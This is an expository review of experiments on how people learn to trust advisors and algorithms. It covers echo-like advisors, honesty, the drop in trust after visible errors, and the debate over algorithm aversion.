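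### When agreement misleads

Agreement stops being a good guide when the advisor's opinions depend on the judge's. The two may get their information from the same source, or the advisor may tailor the advice to what the judge already believes. Suppose an advisor repeats the judge's answer 80% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise. If the judge is right 71% of the time, this advisor is right only 62.6% of the time. To a judge who goes by agreement, the advisor will still seem much better than an independent one who is right 80% of the time, because the independent advisor agrees with the judge on only 62.6% of questions.

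People can use the formula to detect such an echo. An independent advisor, even a perfect one, can agree with the judge no more often than the judge is right. If an advisor agrees 80% of the time with someone who is right 71% of the time, the two must share some errors, unless the record is so short that chance could explain it. But people can use this check only if they know their own accuracy, which is hard to judge without feedback.

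*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, with 360 participants in total, on whom people choose to consult. One of them gave participants a choice between such an echo and such an accurate advisor. Participants first spent a block of rounds with each of two computer-generated advisors, then chose between them in each new round. In the dots task, which had no feedback, they usually had 60 rounds with each advisor before choosing. In the other task, which asked about the dates of historical events, they had 10 to 15. The table shows how often they chose the first advisor named in each row.

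| Pair of advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The figures from 45% to 54% do not differ reliably from an even split. With feedback, participants overwhelmingly chose the accurate advisor over the agreeing one. Without feedback, the group had no consistent preference, but many participants had strong ones. Some always chose the accurate advisor, and others always chose the agreeing one.

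In the version where participants estimated the year of each event, the accurate advisor reduced their average error by 9.7 years and the agreeing advisor reduced it by 1.5. Without feedback, participants who kept returning to the agreeing advisor had little chance of discovering that the accurate one would have helped them more.

The even split without feedback is hard to explain if people use agreement to judge accuracy. In the dots task, the two advisors agreed with participants equally often when the participants were right, but the echo agreed four times as often when they were wrong. People who judge advisors by agreement should therefore favour the echo, whether or not they weight agreement by confidence. One possible explanation is that people do not always choose the advisor they trust more, because some may want a second opinion that could differ from their own.

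The theory fits the accuracy experiments better. In the dates task, participants were right only 59% of the time on their own, so the more accurate advisor agreed with them on 55% of questions and the less accurate one on 52%. After 15 rounds with each, the better advisor would have agreed with them more often than the other only about 58% of the time. That could explain why participants without feedback failed to find the better advisor. Participants with feedback could instead count each advisor's correct answers, which would have put the better advisor ahead about 90% of the time. In the dots task, where people were more accurate and had 60 rounds, agreement alone would have identified the better advisor about 83% of the time. Participants did prefer the better advisor in that task, but only slightly.

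The evidence that feedback removes the preference for agreement is weaker. Participants chose the advisor who agreed with them more 63% of the time without feedback and 52% with it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .14). The advisor who agreed less was also slightly more accurate (71% against 67%), so feedback gave participants a small reason to choose that advisor.

### Learning whether an adviser is honest

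An advisor's honesty doesn't always match how well the advice turns out, since even a lie can happen to help. *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior* (Bellucci, Molter and Park, 2019) used a card game to separate the two. The 31 participants tried to pick the higher of two hidden cards. An advisor who had seen one of the cards told them its number, truthfully or not. Participants then saw both cards, which showed them whether the advisor had been honest and whether they had won or lost €1. Because advisors saw only one card, participants lost more than a third of their rounds even with honest advisors.

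Participants took advice more often from honest advisers than from dishonest ones, but only by about 3 to 10 percentage points. Winning or losing the previous round had no detectable effect on how often they took advice. Brain scans supported this distinction between honesty and outcomes, since activity in one set of regions differed between honest and dishonest advice, and activity in another differed between wins and losses.

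At first, participants trusted honest and dishonest advisers about equally. They then became less willing to take advice from the dishonest advisers and stayed about as willing to take it from the honest ones. This resembles the optimism in the stock experiments, because people who start out trusting have more to learn from a lie than from the truth. Participants took most of the advice from the beginning, so honest advisers had little room to gain influence.

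Participants then decided how much of ten units of money to entrust to each adviser. They believed that the experimenter would triple the sum and that the adviser could return as much as he liked. Those who had taken more advice from honest advisers entrusted more to them, with a correlation of 0.41. Bellucci and colleagues conclude that trust learned in the card game carried over to the new situation. But people who had followed dishonest advisers more often entrusted less to them, with a correlation of −0.37, perhaps because they felt more cheated. Simple carry-over would have produced a positive correlation for dishonest advisers as well.

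People also respond to signals unrelated to an advisor's record. *Trust is a two way street* reports, for example, that people more readily follow advice from advisors who first showed trust in them.

### How fast people learn and where they stop

How quickly people learn which advisors are good depends largely on how much information they get from each round. In experiments by Jaquiery and Yeung, participants who received feedback and had at most 15 rounds with each advisor chose the accurate advisor over the agreeing one 83% of the time. The advisors estimated years, and the difference was easy to see because the accurate one missed by about 4 years on average and the agreeing one by about 16. When advisors said only whether an event came before or after a given date, and were right 80% or 59% of the time, participants chose the better one 67% of the time. Without feedback, people also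 need to be fairly accurate themselves before they can learn much. A conversational AI, like the one in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, also gives people arguments to judge.

Most of the learning may happen early. Pescetelli and Yeung found no notable changes over ten blocks of trials in their first experiment. But participants had already spent about 20 rounds with each advisor by the first rating after the start, so their opinions may have settled by then.

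More experience with an advisor does not always make people judge him more accurately. In simulations by Leong and Zaki, after about 20 rounds an unbiased learner lost its optimism about the advisor who was right half the time, while a learner with confirmation bias kept betting on him. In their model, if a biased learner expects an accuracy of 0.75, a success raises the estimate by exactly as much as an error lowers it, so an advisor who is right half the time can keep that reputation indefinitely. An unbiased learner with the same expectation would lower the estimate three times as much after an error as they would raise it after a success. At 0.62, where the average participant began, the biased learner's estimate drifts downward, but only about a quarter as fast as it should.

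Reliance can also level off too low, as it did in the experiments by Zonca and colleagues. Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they cannot see the advisor's reasons. If so, a longer record alone may never bring reliance up to the ideal weight, because people would still not know those reasons.

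## What does a visible error do to trust?

An error can only damage trust if the judge notices it. When participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues got no feedback, an AI that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. Researchers studying how trust falls therefore usually reveal the correct answer after every round. Many of their experiments concern automated machines and simple decision aids, and often measure reported trust rather than reliance.

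### How far trust falls

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changed after each error. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later completed 40 rounds in which they had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each round they chose alone, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. Because there were only two options, they could also work out whether the aid had been right. After each round they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

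| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a correct one raised it, but the drop was still only 4 or 5 points out of 100. At these rates, it takes two to four correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one.

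Earlier experiments had found steeper drops in trust, but with very few errors. In 1992, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump failed twice in 50 trials. Trust rose gently while the pump worked and fell sharply each time it failed. Failures that rare might have shocked people simply because they were new. Yang and colleagues found that errors still changed trust more than successes did when the aid made 12 errors in 40 rounds.

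Yang's research group describes three patterns in how trust in automation changes. Continuity means that trust at one moment depends strongly on trust the moment before. Negativity bias means that one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it. Stabilisation means that an average person's trust settles over repeated use of the same machine.

The figures from the 2021 experiment hint at stabilisation, though the experiment did not test it directly. If every success had added 1.5 points and every error had subtracted 4.2, the groups with the best and worst aids would have ended about 45 points apart. They ended 25 points apart, at 82 and 57. Either the changes became smaller as people gained experience, or some participants had reached the end of the scale.

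Participants' stronger reaction to errors need not be a bias. Someone who follows Beta updating and thinks an advisor is right 75% of the time would also lower their trust three times as much after an error as they would raise it after a success. By the same reasoning, the asymmetry should be much larger for the aid that was right 90% of the time than for the one that was right 70%. Yang and colleagues found no such difference, but with 75 people split between three aids, they could easily have missed one.

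The asymmetry disappears in an experiment where errors were about as common as successes. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had 88 people play 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against a human opponent with help from a learning algorithm. Players picked a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and kept their move or switched. Someone who always followed the algorithm would have won about 35% of rounds and lost about 31%. After following advice that contradicted their first choice, players rejected the next recommendation 16% of the time if they had won, 28% if they had drawn and 37% if they had lost. Compared with a draw, a win therefore changed their behaviour at least as much as a loss did. This would be expected if people react to surprise, since wins and losses were about equally surprising.

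Human advisors also lose trust when they make errors. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants dealt with a human expert and an AI assistant, and bad advice lowered their trust and their opinion of the expert's knowledge. Whether people punish algorithms more harshly for the same mistake is a separate question.

### Many people do not react at all

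An average fall of 4 points, like an average weight of advice, can hide large differences between people. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 participants each completed 30 rounds with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each round, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was right and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67% of rounds, they did not change this estimate.

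On average, participants' stated beliefs moved about half as far as they would under Beta updating. Some reports did not move at all, and those that did moved by about the right amount. If two-thirds of people ignored an error like this, an average fall of 4 points would come from falls of about 12 points among the remaining third.

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast between people who react and people who don't. Someone whose belief shifts from 80% to 78% may not bother to change the number they report, and leaving out the unchanged reports makes the rest look more responsive. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

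They also found that participants were more likely to revise the figure when the outcome was further from what they had expected. For someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, an error differs from that expectation by 80 points and a success by only 20, so the error is more likely to prompt a revision. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* reports a similar conclusion from a deepfake-detection task, in which people's willingness to agree with an AI depended on how capable they expected it to be.

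People also differ in how their trust changes over time. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, sorted 130 users of an automated threat detector into three types according to how their trust changed, as Guo and Yang had done with a smaller group. Gill and colleagues found that the half of players who rejected advice less often did so in 20% of rounds, compared with 51% for the other half, and that this gap widened as the game went on.

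### Early and late errors

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 participants to evaluate 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. The algorithm made a mistake either early or late in the series. Reported trust fell in both conditions and soon recovered. Reliance on its advice fell only after the early mistake, and also recovered. Kahr and colleagues conclude that people who have seen a system perform well are more tolerant of its occasional failures.

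That explanation fits an earlier experiment on repeated legal decisions, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), in which reported trust rose as people worked with an accurate model. An early error comes before trust has had time to grow. Kahr's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, adds that some first experiences anchor people's behaviour, so they rely on the system too much or too little for a while.

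Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, seem to have found the opposite. Their 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. An AI classified 14 images for them and made at most one mistake, always a false alarm. Trust was lowest, at 3.01 out of 5, when the mistake came in the last image, compared with 3.11 when it came in the first.

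The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Kahr and colleagues tracked trust during the task and measured how far it fell after each error. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, at the end. By then, participants who saw an early mistake had since seen 13 correct classifications, while those who saw a late one had seen no more classifications. Freel and colleagues' result shows that a recent error lowers trust more than an old one, but not that an advisor with a good record loses more trust when it errs.

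Even that conclusion is tentative. Trust was lowest in the group that saw a severe mistake in the last image of the military task. Freel and colleagues report that it was significantly lower than in several other groups, but these did not include the group that saw an equally severe mistake in the first image. Comparing those two groups would separate the effect of timing from that of severity.

A small student experiment presented by the Berlin University Alliance also found that people rated an AI as less trustworthy after a late error than after an early one. The weight they gave its advice did not differ, perhaps because many never noticed the error. Findings on robots are mixed as well. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which a failure at the end of a task damaged trust most, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning.

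The evidence from rock–paper–scissors is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Gill and colleagues write there that players underused the algorithm "particularly after early errors", but the number of errors in the first five or ten rounds did not reliably correlate with how often players rejected advice later (correlations of 0.14 and 0.17). The correlation became reliable only when the count covered at least the first 15 rounds, and it reached about 0.30 over the first 20 to 25. Successes in the first five rounds already predicted later reliance.

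This does not show that later errors matter more, because 25 rounds give a better measure of an algorithm's performance than five. It also does not show that the errors caused the rejections. An algorithm that did badly early on against an unpredictable opponent may have kept doing badly, so players may have had good reason to ignore it.

An early error seems more likely to change what people do, while a recent error has more effect on what they say about the advisor. Only the experiment by Kahr and colleagues clearly shows the greater effect of early errors on behavior, and it used a single kind of task.

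### Errors that cost the judge something

Errors seem to damage trust most when they lead people away from an answer they already had right. In the picture experiment, trust fell by 5.0 points when participants first chose correctly and then switched to the wrong picture on the aid's recommendation. It fell by only 3.7 points when they kept their correct answer despite the bad recommendation.

Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the aid was equally wrong both times and only the result differed. Another possible explanation is that those who followed the bad recommendation had more trust to lose, because people are more likely to follow an aid they trust.

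Rock–paper–scissors players reacted similarly. When they changed their choice on the algorithm's advice and lost, they became more likely to reject its next recommendation if their first choice would have won. If that choice would only have drawn, the loss had no reliable effect. Players were more lenient with themselves after rejecting the advice, since they rejected the next recommendation about as often following a draw as following a win, although a draw gave them less reason to be pleased with their choice.

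Professionals show the pattern too. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, had 50 licensed pharmacists check whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription, with help from an image-recognition system that was right 79% of the time. In one version of the task, the pharmacists saw the system's answer before deciding. In another, the system intervened only if its answer differed from their decision.

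The system sometimes failed to recognise the correct pills. When it then challenged a pharmacist who had rightly accepted them, trust fell about 2 points further than when the pharmacist had seen the same mistaken verdict before deciding. It fell about 7 points further than when the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the pills and the system therefore raised no challenge. This second difference is uncertain and could be anywhere from 1 to 14 points, but people appear to forgive an error more easily when they have made it themselves.

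This is a problem for any advisor meant to catch mistakes. It is useful only when it disagrees, but it loses the most trust when it disagrees and is wrong. An advisor that rarely challenged anyone would avoid this loss but would also do less good.

Trust depends on how serious an error is as well as on how it affects the judge's own answer. Before their main experiment, Freel and colleagues had 117 people rate the severity of various false alarms. Trust averaged 3.35 out of 5 when the last image produced a mild false alarm and 2.72 when it produced a severe one. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military task, a severe final error left trust 0.85 points lower than no error. In the social media task, the difference was 0.55 points and could have been due to chance.

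These participants only imagined the consequences, and each of the 16 groups had about 23 people. The experiment supports the idea that a serious error can outweigh a run of correct answers, but we cannot tell from it how serious the error has to be.

### How lost trust affects the next decision

A fall in trust does harm if it leads the judge to reject good advice later. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) studied this with doctors diagnosing patients and laypeople answering science questions. Each participant worked on 30 problems with a simulated AI that gave an answer and a confidence level. After learning each correct answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10.

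When the doctors disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they refused to change their minds 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. But they also accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The AI's stated confidence was well calibrated in this task, so it was a better guide to each diagnosis than the doctors' general trust in the AI, but that trust still seems to have influenced them.

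Across the tasks, trust ratings had correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer. These correlations were calculated by pooling everyone's decisions at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individuals. Reliance rises steadily with trust across the group, but a single person's rating predicts their next decision much less accurately. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately infer from people's behaviour when their trust was especially high or low.

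The researchers then tried to correct the distortion. When trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which cut the rejection of correct advice by 13–31%. When trust was high, it gave reasons why it might be wrong, which cut the acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23%. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also helped. A message claiming that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

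When the AI gave supporting reasons for every answer, the doctors became less accurate overall. The method therefore depends on timing the reasons to how much the user trusts the AI at that moment, which these experiments measured by asking users after every problem.

### Is it a collapse?

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it was correct. If a few errors were enough to destroy trust, an AI that was wrong this often would soon have no influence.

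The 68 clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations and more than four-fifths of the right ones. The 17th recommendation was correct, and 53 clinicians accepted it despite the errors they had already seen.

In one set of cases, trust fell from 5.0 for the first recommendation to 3.2 for the last. In the second set, it went from 4.8 to 4.3 with no steady decline. Choudhury and colleagues cannot say why the results differed, because the two sets contained different patients and only the second had a 45-second limit per case.

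The sharpest drop in trust came in the first set, where the first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. Trust fell from 5.4 on the fourth to 3.6 on the fifth, but the clinicians gave these ratings before learning that the fifth was wrong. They were reacting to a recommendation that seemed implausible, not to a proven error. Even so, 28 of the 68 clinicians accepted it.

Bad recommendations may be harder to spot in difficult cases. Clinicians' trust in right and wrong recommendations differed less for cases they found hard, and differed more among clinicians with over ten years of experience. These results come from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. They suggest that an advisor may lose less trust for errors on hard questions partly because fewer people notice the errors.

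Low trust in one recommendation carried over only partly to the next. When a trust rating was one point lower, the rating on the following case was about a quarter of a point lower. Trust also does not always follow performance. Choudhury and colleagues cite experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust in automation sometimes fell while its reliability was improving.

The typical loss of trust after one error is partial, and a large minority or even a majority of people may not change their opinion at all, so "collapse" is too strong a word for most people's reaction. Their behaviour can change more abruptly. Yang and colleagues describe earlier research in which people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise did the work by hand. By that rule, someone whose confidence in themselves is 70 would stop using an aid after a typical loss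 of 4 points if their trust in it had been 72, but would keep using it if their trust had been 85.

This could also explain why late errors in the legal task lowered trust but not reliance, since by then trust may have been well above the threshold at which people stop following advice. That threshold can move. Gill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and others in which inaccurate advice from an algorithm lowered people's confidence in themselves as well as in the algorithm. A judge who loses both kinds of confidence may keep following an advisor they no longer trust much.

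## Are algorithms punished more than people for the same mistake?

Machines and human advisors both lose trust when they make mistakes. The belief that machines lose more comes in large part from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported five experiments. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the human forecaster they could choose instead. Some later experiments also found that machines lose more trust, but others found no difference or found that humans lose more. The result seems to depend largely on whether people compare the algorithm with themselves or with someone else, and on whether they choose once or many times.

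The term "algorithm aversion" now covers more than the claim Dietvorst and colleagues made in 2015, which was about what happens after people see an algorithm err. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, include "softer" forms, in which people prefer human forecasters in the abstract, without clear evidence about whether humans or algorithms forecast better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as if it showed a general dislike of algorithms.

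### Betting on a statistical model

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They saw information about past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built from data on hundreds of earlier students made the same predictions. Unlike a conversational AI, it could not discuss or defend them.

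In an initial practice phase, one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. A second group made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten forecasts, and participants got no feedback while making them.

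The experiment measured one all-or-nothing decision after a practice phase, so it could not show how trust changed from error to error. Participants were also reacting to many errors rather than one, because the model's predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average.

People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing their own results did not significantly reduce how often people chose themselves. In a second experiment, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and they showed the same reluctance to choose the model under three payment rules. In two more experiments, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task in which the model's advantage was much larger. In the last experiment, each participant chose between the model and another person, who had taken part in the first experiment.

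The table covers the four experiments that varied what people saw. The last two columns show how much lower average confidence in a forecaster (on a scale from 1 to 5) was among people who had seen its results.

| Task | Human alternative | Participants | Human's extra error | Fall in confidence in model | Fall in confidence in human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Oneself | 361 | 15% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
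| Students | Another person | 354 | 15% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Airline passengers | Oneself | 410 | 97% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Airline passengers (repeat) | Oneself | 1,036 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Confidence in the model fell significantly every time, while confidence in the human fell significantly only when the human was someone else. Part of the gap between machines and humans may therefore arise because people lose less confidence in themselves than in other forecasters. This cannot explain the whole gap, because confidence in the model still fell about twice as much as confidence in the other person, who had made larger errors.

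The effect on people's choices also varied between experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues compared participants who had seen both forecasters' results with those who had not seen the model's. Their test statistics imply that seeing the results correlated with rejecting the model at 0.38 in the first experiment, 0.23 when the alternative was another person, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments. People may be more forgiving when an algorithm's advantage is large. But the weaker effect in the airline experiments could also be because they ran online, had ten practice forecasts instead of 15, and had participants choose a forecaster for only one forecast.

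Some participants had good reason to choose their own forecasts over the model's. In the first experiment, the model did better over the 15 practice forecasts for only 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of results. When Dietvorst and colleagues analyzed only people who had seen the model do better, the effect remained significant in three of the four experiments but not in the smaller airline experiment (p = .11).

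### Did people learn too much from the model's errors?

Participants also estimated how accurate the model and their own forecasts would be, and these estimates make their reaction look less unfair. In the first experiment, people with no practice expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time and expected to do so themselves 37% of the time. The true figures were about 18% and 14%. People who had seen only the model's results lowered their estimate for the model to 28%, but still expected to succeed 33% of the time themselves. Given those beliefs, it made sense to bet on themselves. Their mistake was to overrate their own forecasts even more than they overrated the model's.

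In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. People who had watched the model expected it to get 15, and people who had seen their own results expected to get eight. Both estimates fell by about half, so the model lost no more than the human did in proportion. On the confidence scale, however, confidence in the model fell by 0.3 points, while confidence in the human barely changed. How much more trust the model loses than the human therefore depends on how researchers ask the question.

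Beliefs about accuracy do not explain every choice. In the first experiment, people who had seen both sets of results estimated the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32%, but they tended to choose themselves. Across all five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about ability from aversion to the act of choosing an algorithm. Betting on the human when confidence is equal looks like the second kind. But a five-point scale is coarse, so two people who both answer "3" may not hold quite the same belief.

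### Bad advice from machines, people and crowds

Taking advice differs from betting on one forecaster because people can move part of the way toward the advice. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, compared how people used advice from a human and from an automated advisor. Participants forecast the scheduling of hospital operations, according to the news report *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016). They did not use human advice more than automated advice in general, but after bad advice, their use of automated advice fell significantly more.

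This is better evidence of a penalty specific to machines than most of the betting experiments provide, because neither advisor was the participant. Prahl and Van Swol also found that people felt they had much more in common with the human advisor, although they had no relationship with either. That might have made them more lenient towards the human, but the finding does not show that it did.

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021), Bogert, Schecter and Watson asked participants to guess how many people were in a photograph, then showed them another estimate. The researchers said it came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In their third experiment, half of the advice was exactly right and half was double the true number.

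Participants gave bad advice less weight than good advice, by 11 percentage points for the crowd and just over 14 for the algorithm. The algorithm's extra penalty of 3.5 points barely reached statistical significance (p = .043), and it was smaller than the algorithm's overall advantage of about 6 points. So people seem to have followed the algorithm's bad advice more than equally bad advice from the crowd.

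Bogert and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to the bad advice itself, rather than how much trust they lost after an error. Participants may have doubted that advice because the number looked too high, and a person can reject one implausible estimate from an algorithm and still follow the next. Prahl and Van Swol's result is therefore closer to the original claim, while Bogert and colleagues' result suggests that people hold an algorithm's individual answers to a slightly higher standard.

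### Expecting perfection and doubting that machines learn

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls this the "perfect automation schema". People who hold it see any machine error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate, but blame human errors on circumstances. This reaction can be reasonable if the expectation is correct, as the earlier calculation with excellent and mediocre advisors showed.

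*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier work for both parts of this explanation. Dzindolet and others reported in 2002 that people often credit algorithms with near-perfect performance. Renier and others reported in 2021 that people lose trust in algorithms more quickly after errors, regardless of how serious the errors are.

In the airline experiments, participants with no practice predicted that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They overestimated themselves by an even larger ratio, predicting 17 and getting two. Unrealistic expectations alone therefore do not explain why participants lost more confidence in the model than in themselves.

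Two other results count against the explanation. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had watched the model said it had done about as well as they expected, although they may have misremembered their expectations. In the larger one, watching the model made people less likely to bet on it, even if they thought it was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Among people who thought this, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55%, still a majority, if they had.

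Expectations may matter more in some fields than in others. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, suggests that algorithms can meet lay people's hopes for near-perfect predictions in deterministic domains but may fall short of them elsewhere. Nobody can predict a student's career with near-perfect accuracy, so even the best algorithm will disappoint people who expect it to.

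A second explanation is that people think machines cannot learn. People have more reason to leave an advisor that will repeat its mistake. Participants in the betting experiments rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. On a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant the human was much better, both ratings averaged between 3.6 and 3.9.

Participants overestimated how much people learn, at least over a short session. In the second experiment, their own forecasts were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles in the practice phase and 28.6 in the paid rounds, while the model's average error stayed at 22.6. Dietvorst and colleagues treated the ratings of learning as exploratory and did not test whether these beliefs caused people to reject the model.

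### When people give algorithms more weight

People often prefer algorithms before they see any errors. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants were told the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people.

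People also gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic when they forecast the popularity of songs and when they predicted romantic attraction. Researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. However, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts did not favour the algorithm. They gave its advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

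These findings do not contradict the original experiments. As Logg and colleagues note, participants in the 2015 experiments who had no practice also chose the algorithm more often than the human. An algorithm can start with more influence than a person, lose more of it after the same mistake, and still have more left if its initial advantage is large enough.

### Insulin doses and repeated choices

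Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* is the most direct challenge to the original claim. Across 221,000 decisions about insulin doses, patients increased their use of the algorithm more after their own mistakes than they reduced it after the algorithm's mistakes. If people lost confidence in algorithms faster than in themselves, the reduction should have been larger than the increase.

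Over many decisions, such a difference could add up. Suppose each mistake by the algorithm lowers a patient's use of it by two percentage points, and each mistake by the patient raises it by three. After ten mistakes by each, use would be 10 points higher than before. If the two figures were reversed, it would be 10 points lower.

Data like these are easy to misread because patients choose when to follow the algorithm. A patient might follow it 70% of the time out of habit and learn nothing from mistakes. The chance of following it on the next dose is then always 70%, which looks like a 30-point fall from 100% if the patient followed it on the last dose, or a 70-point rise from zero if the patient chose alone. Habit alone could therefore make patients look more forgiving of the algorithm's mistakes than of their own, unless the analysis compares mistakes with similar decisions that turned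 out well.

In a controlled laboratory experiment, the asymmetry favoured humans when people made a single decision, as in the 2015 experiments, but favoured the algorithm when they decided repeatedly, as in the insulin data. This separately supports Lin's conclusion that feedback about performance is not a fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may even increase the use of algorithms over time.

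It is less clear why repetition reverses the asymmetry. People who abandon an algorithm in a repeated task then make their own mistakes, which may lead them to return to it. A one-shot choice gives them no opportunity to reconsider. Repetition also makes it less risky to try the algorithm again, because a poor choice affects only one round. Either explanation fits Lin's results.

The insulin study compares an algorithm with the person using it. It does not show how patients would have reacted to the same mistakes from a doctor, so Prahl and Van Swol could still be right that machines lose more trust than human advisors do. But people in the 2015 experiments also mostly had to choose between an algorithm and themselves, and the insulin data are a serious counterexample for that choice.

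### Which differences explain the conflicting results?

Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of someone else's. Participants in the 2015 experiments were likewise more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, although this comparison is between separate experiments. According to Tse et al. (2024), Logg and colleagues suggested that much "algorithm aversion" may be a general aversion to advice, because people favour their own judgment whatever the source of the alternative.

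The same ambiguity affects a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public using an AI decision aid. It classed any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion and found a rate of about 45% in both groups. Rejecting correct advice was more common than accepting incorrect advice. But the paper acknowledges that people may have kept their first answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI. The study had no group that received the same advice from a person, so the 45% could be ordinary egocentric discounting.

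When a person and an AI advise together, the person may take most of the blame. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studied human advisors who worked with an AI assistant that helped detect and correct errors. Errors lowered trust mainly in the human, while the AI got little or no credit for its help. The human gave the advice, so people may punish whoever seems responsible for it, whether human or machine.

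The size of the error matters too. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), which shares its main title with Prahl and Van Swol's paper, participants learned how large a forecaster's previous error had been before choosing between an AI and a human. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller or the human's became larger. When both had made the same error, participants did not abandon the AI.

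That result directly tests whether people punish algorithms more for the same mistake, and it suggests that they don't. It also weakens the perfection explanation, because people turned away when the AI's error was larger than they expected from a human, not because it was larger than they expected from the AI. This could explain part of the first experiment in 2015, where people expected to come within five percentiles 37% of the time and watched a model that did so only 18% of the time.

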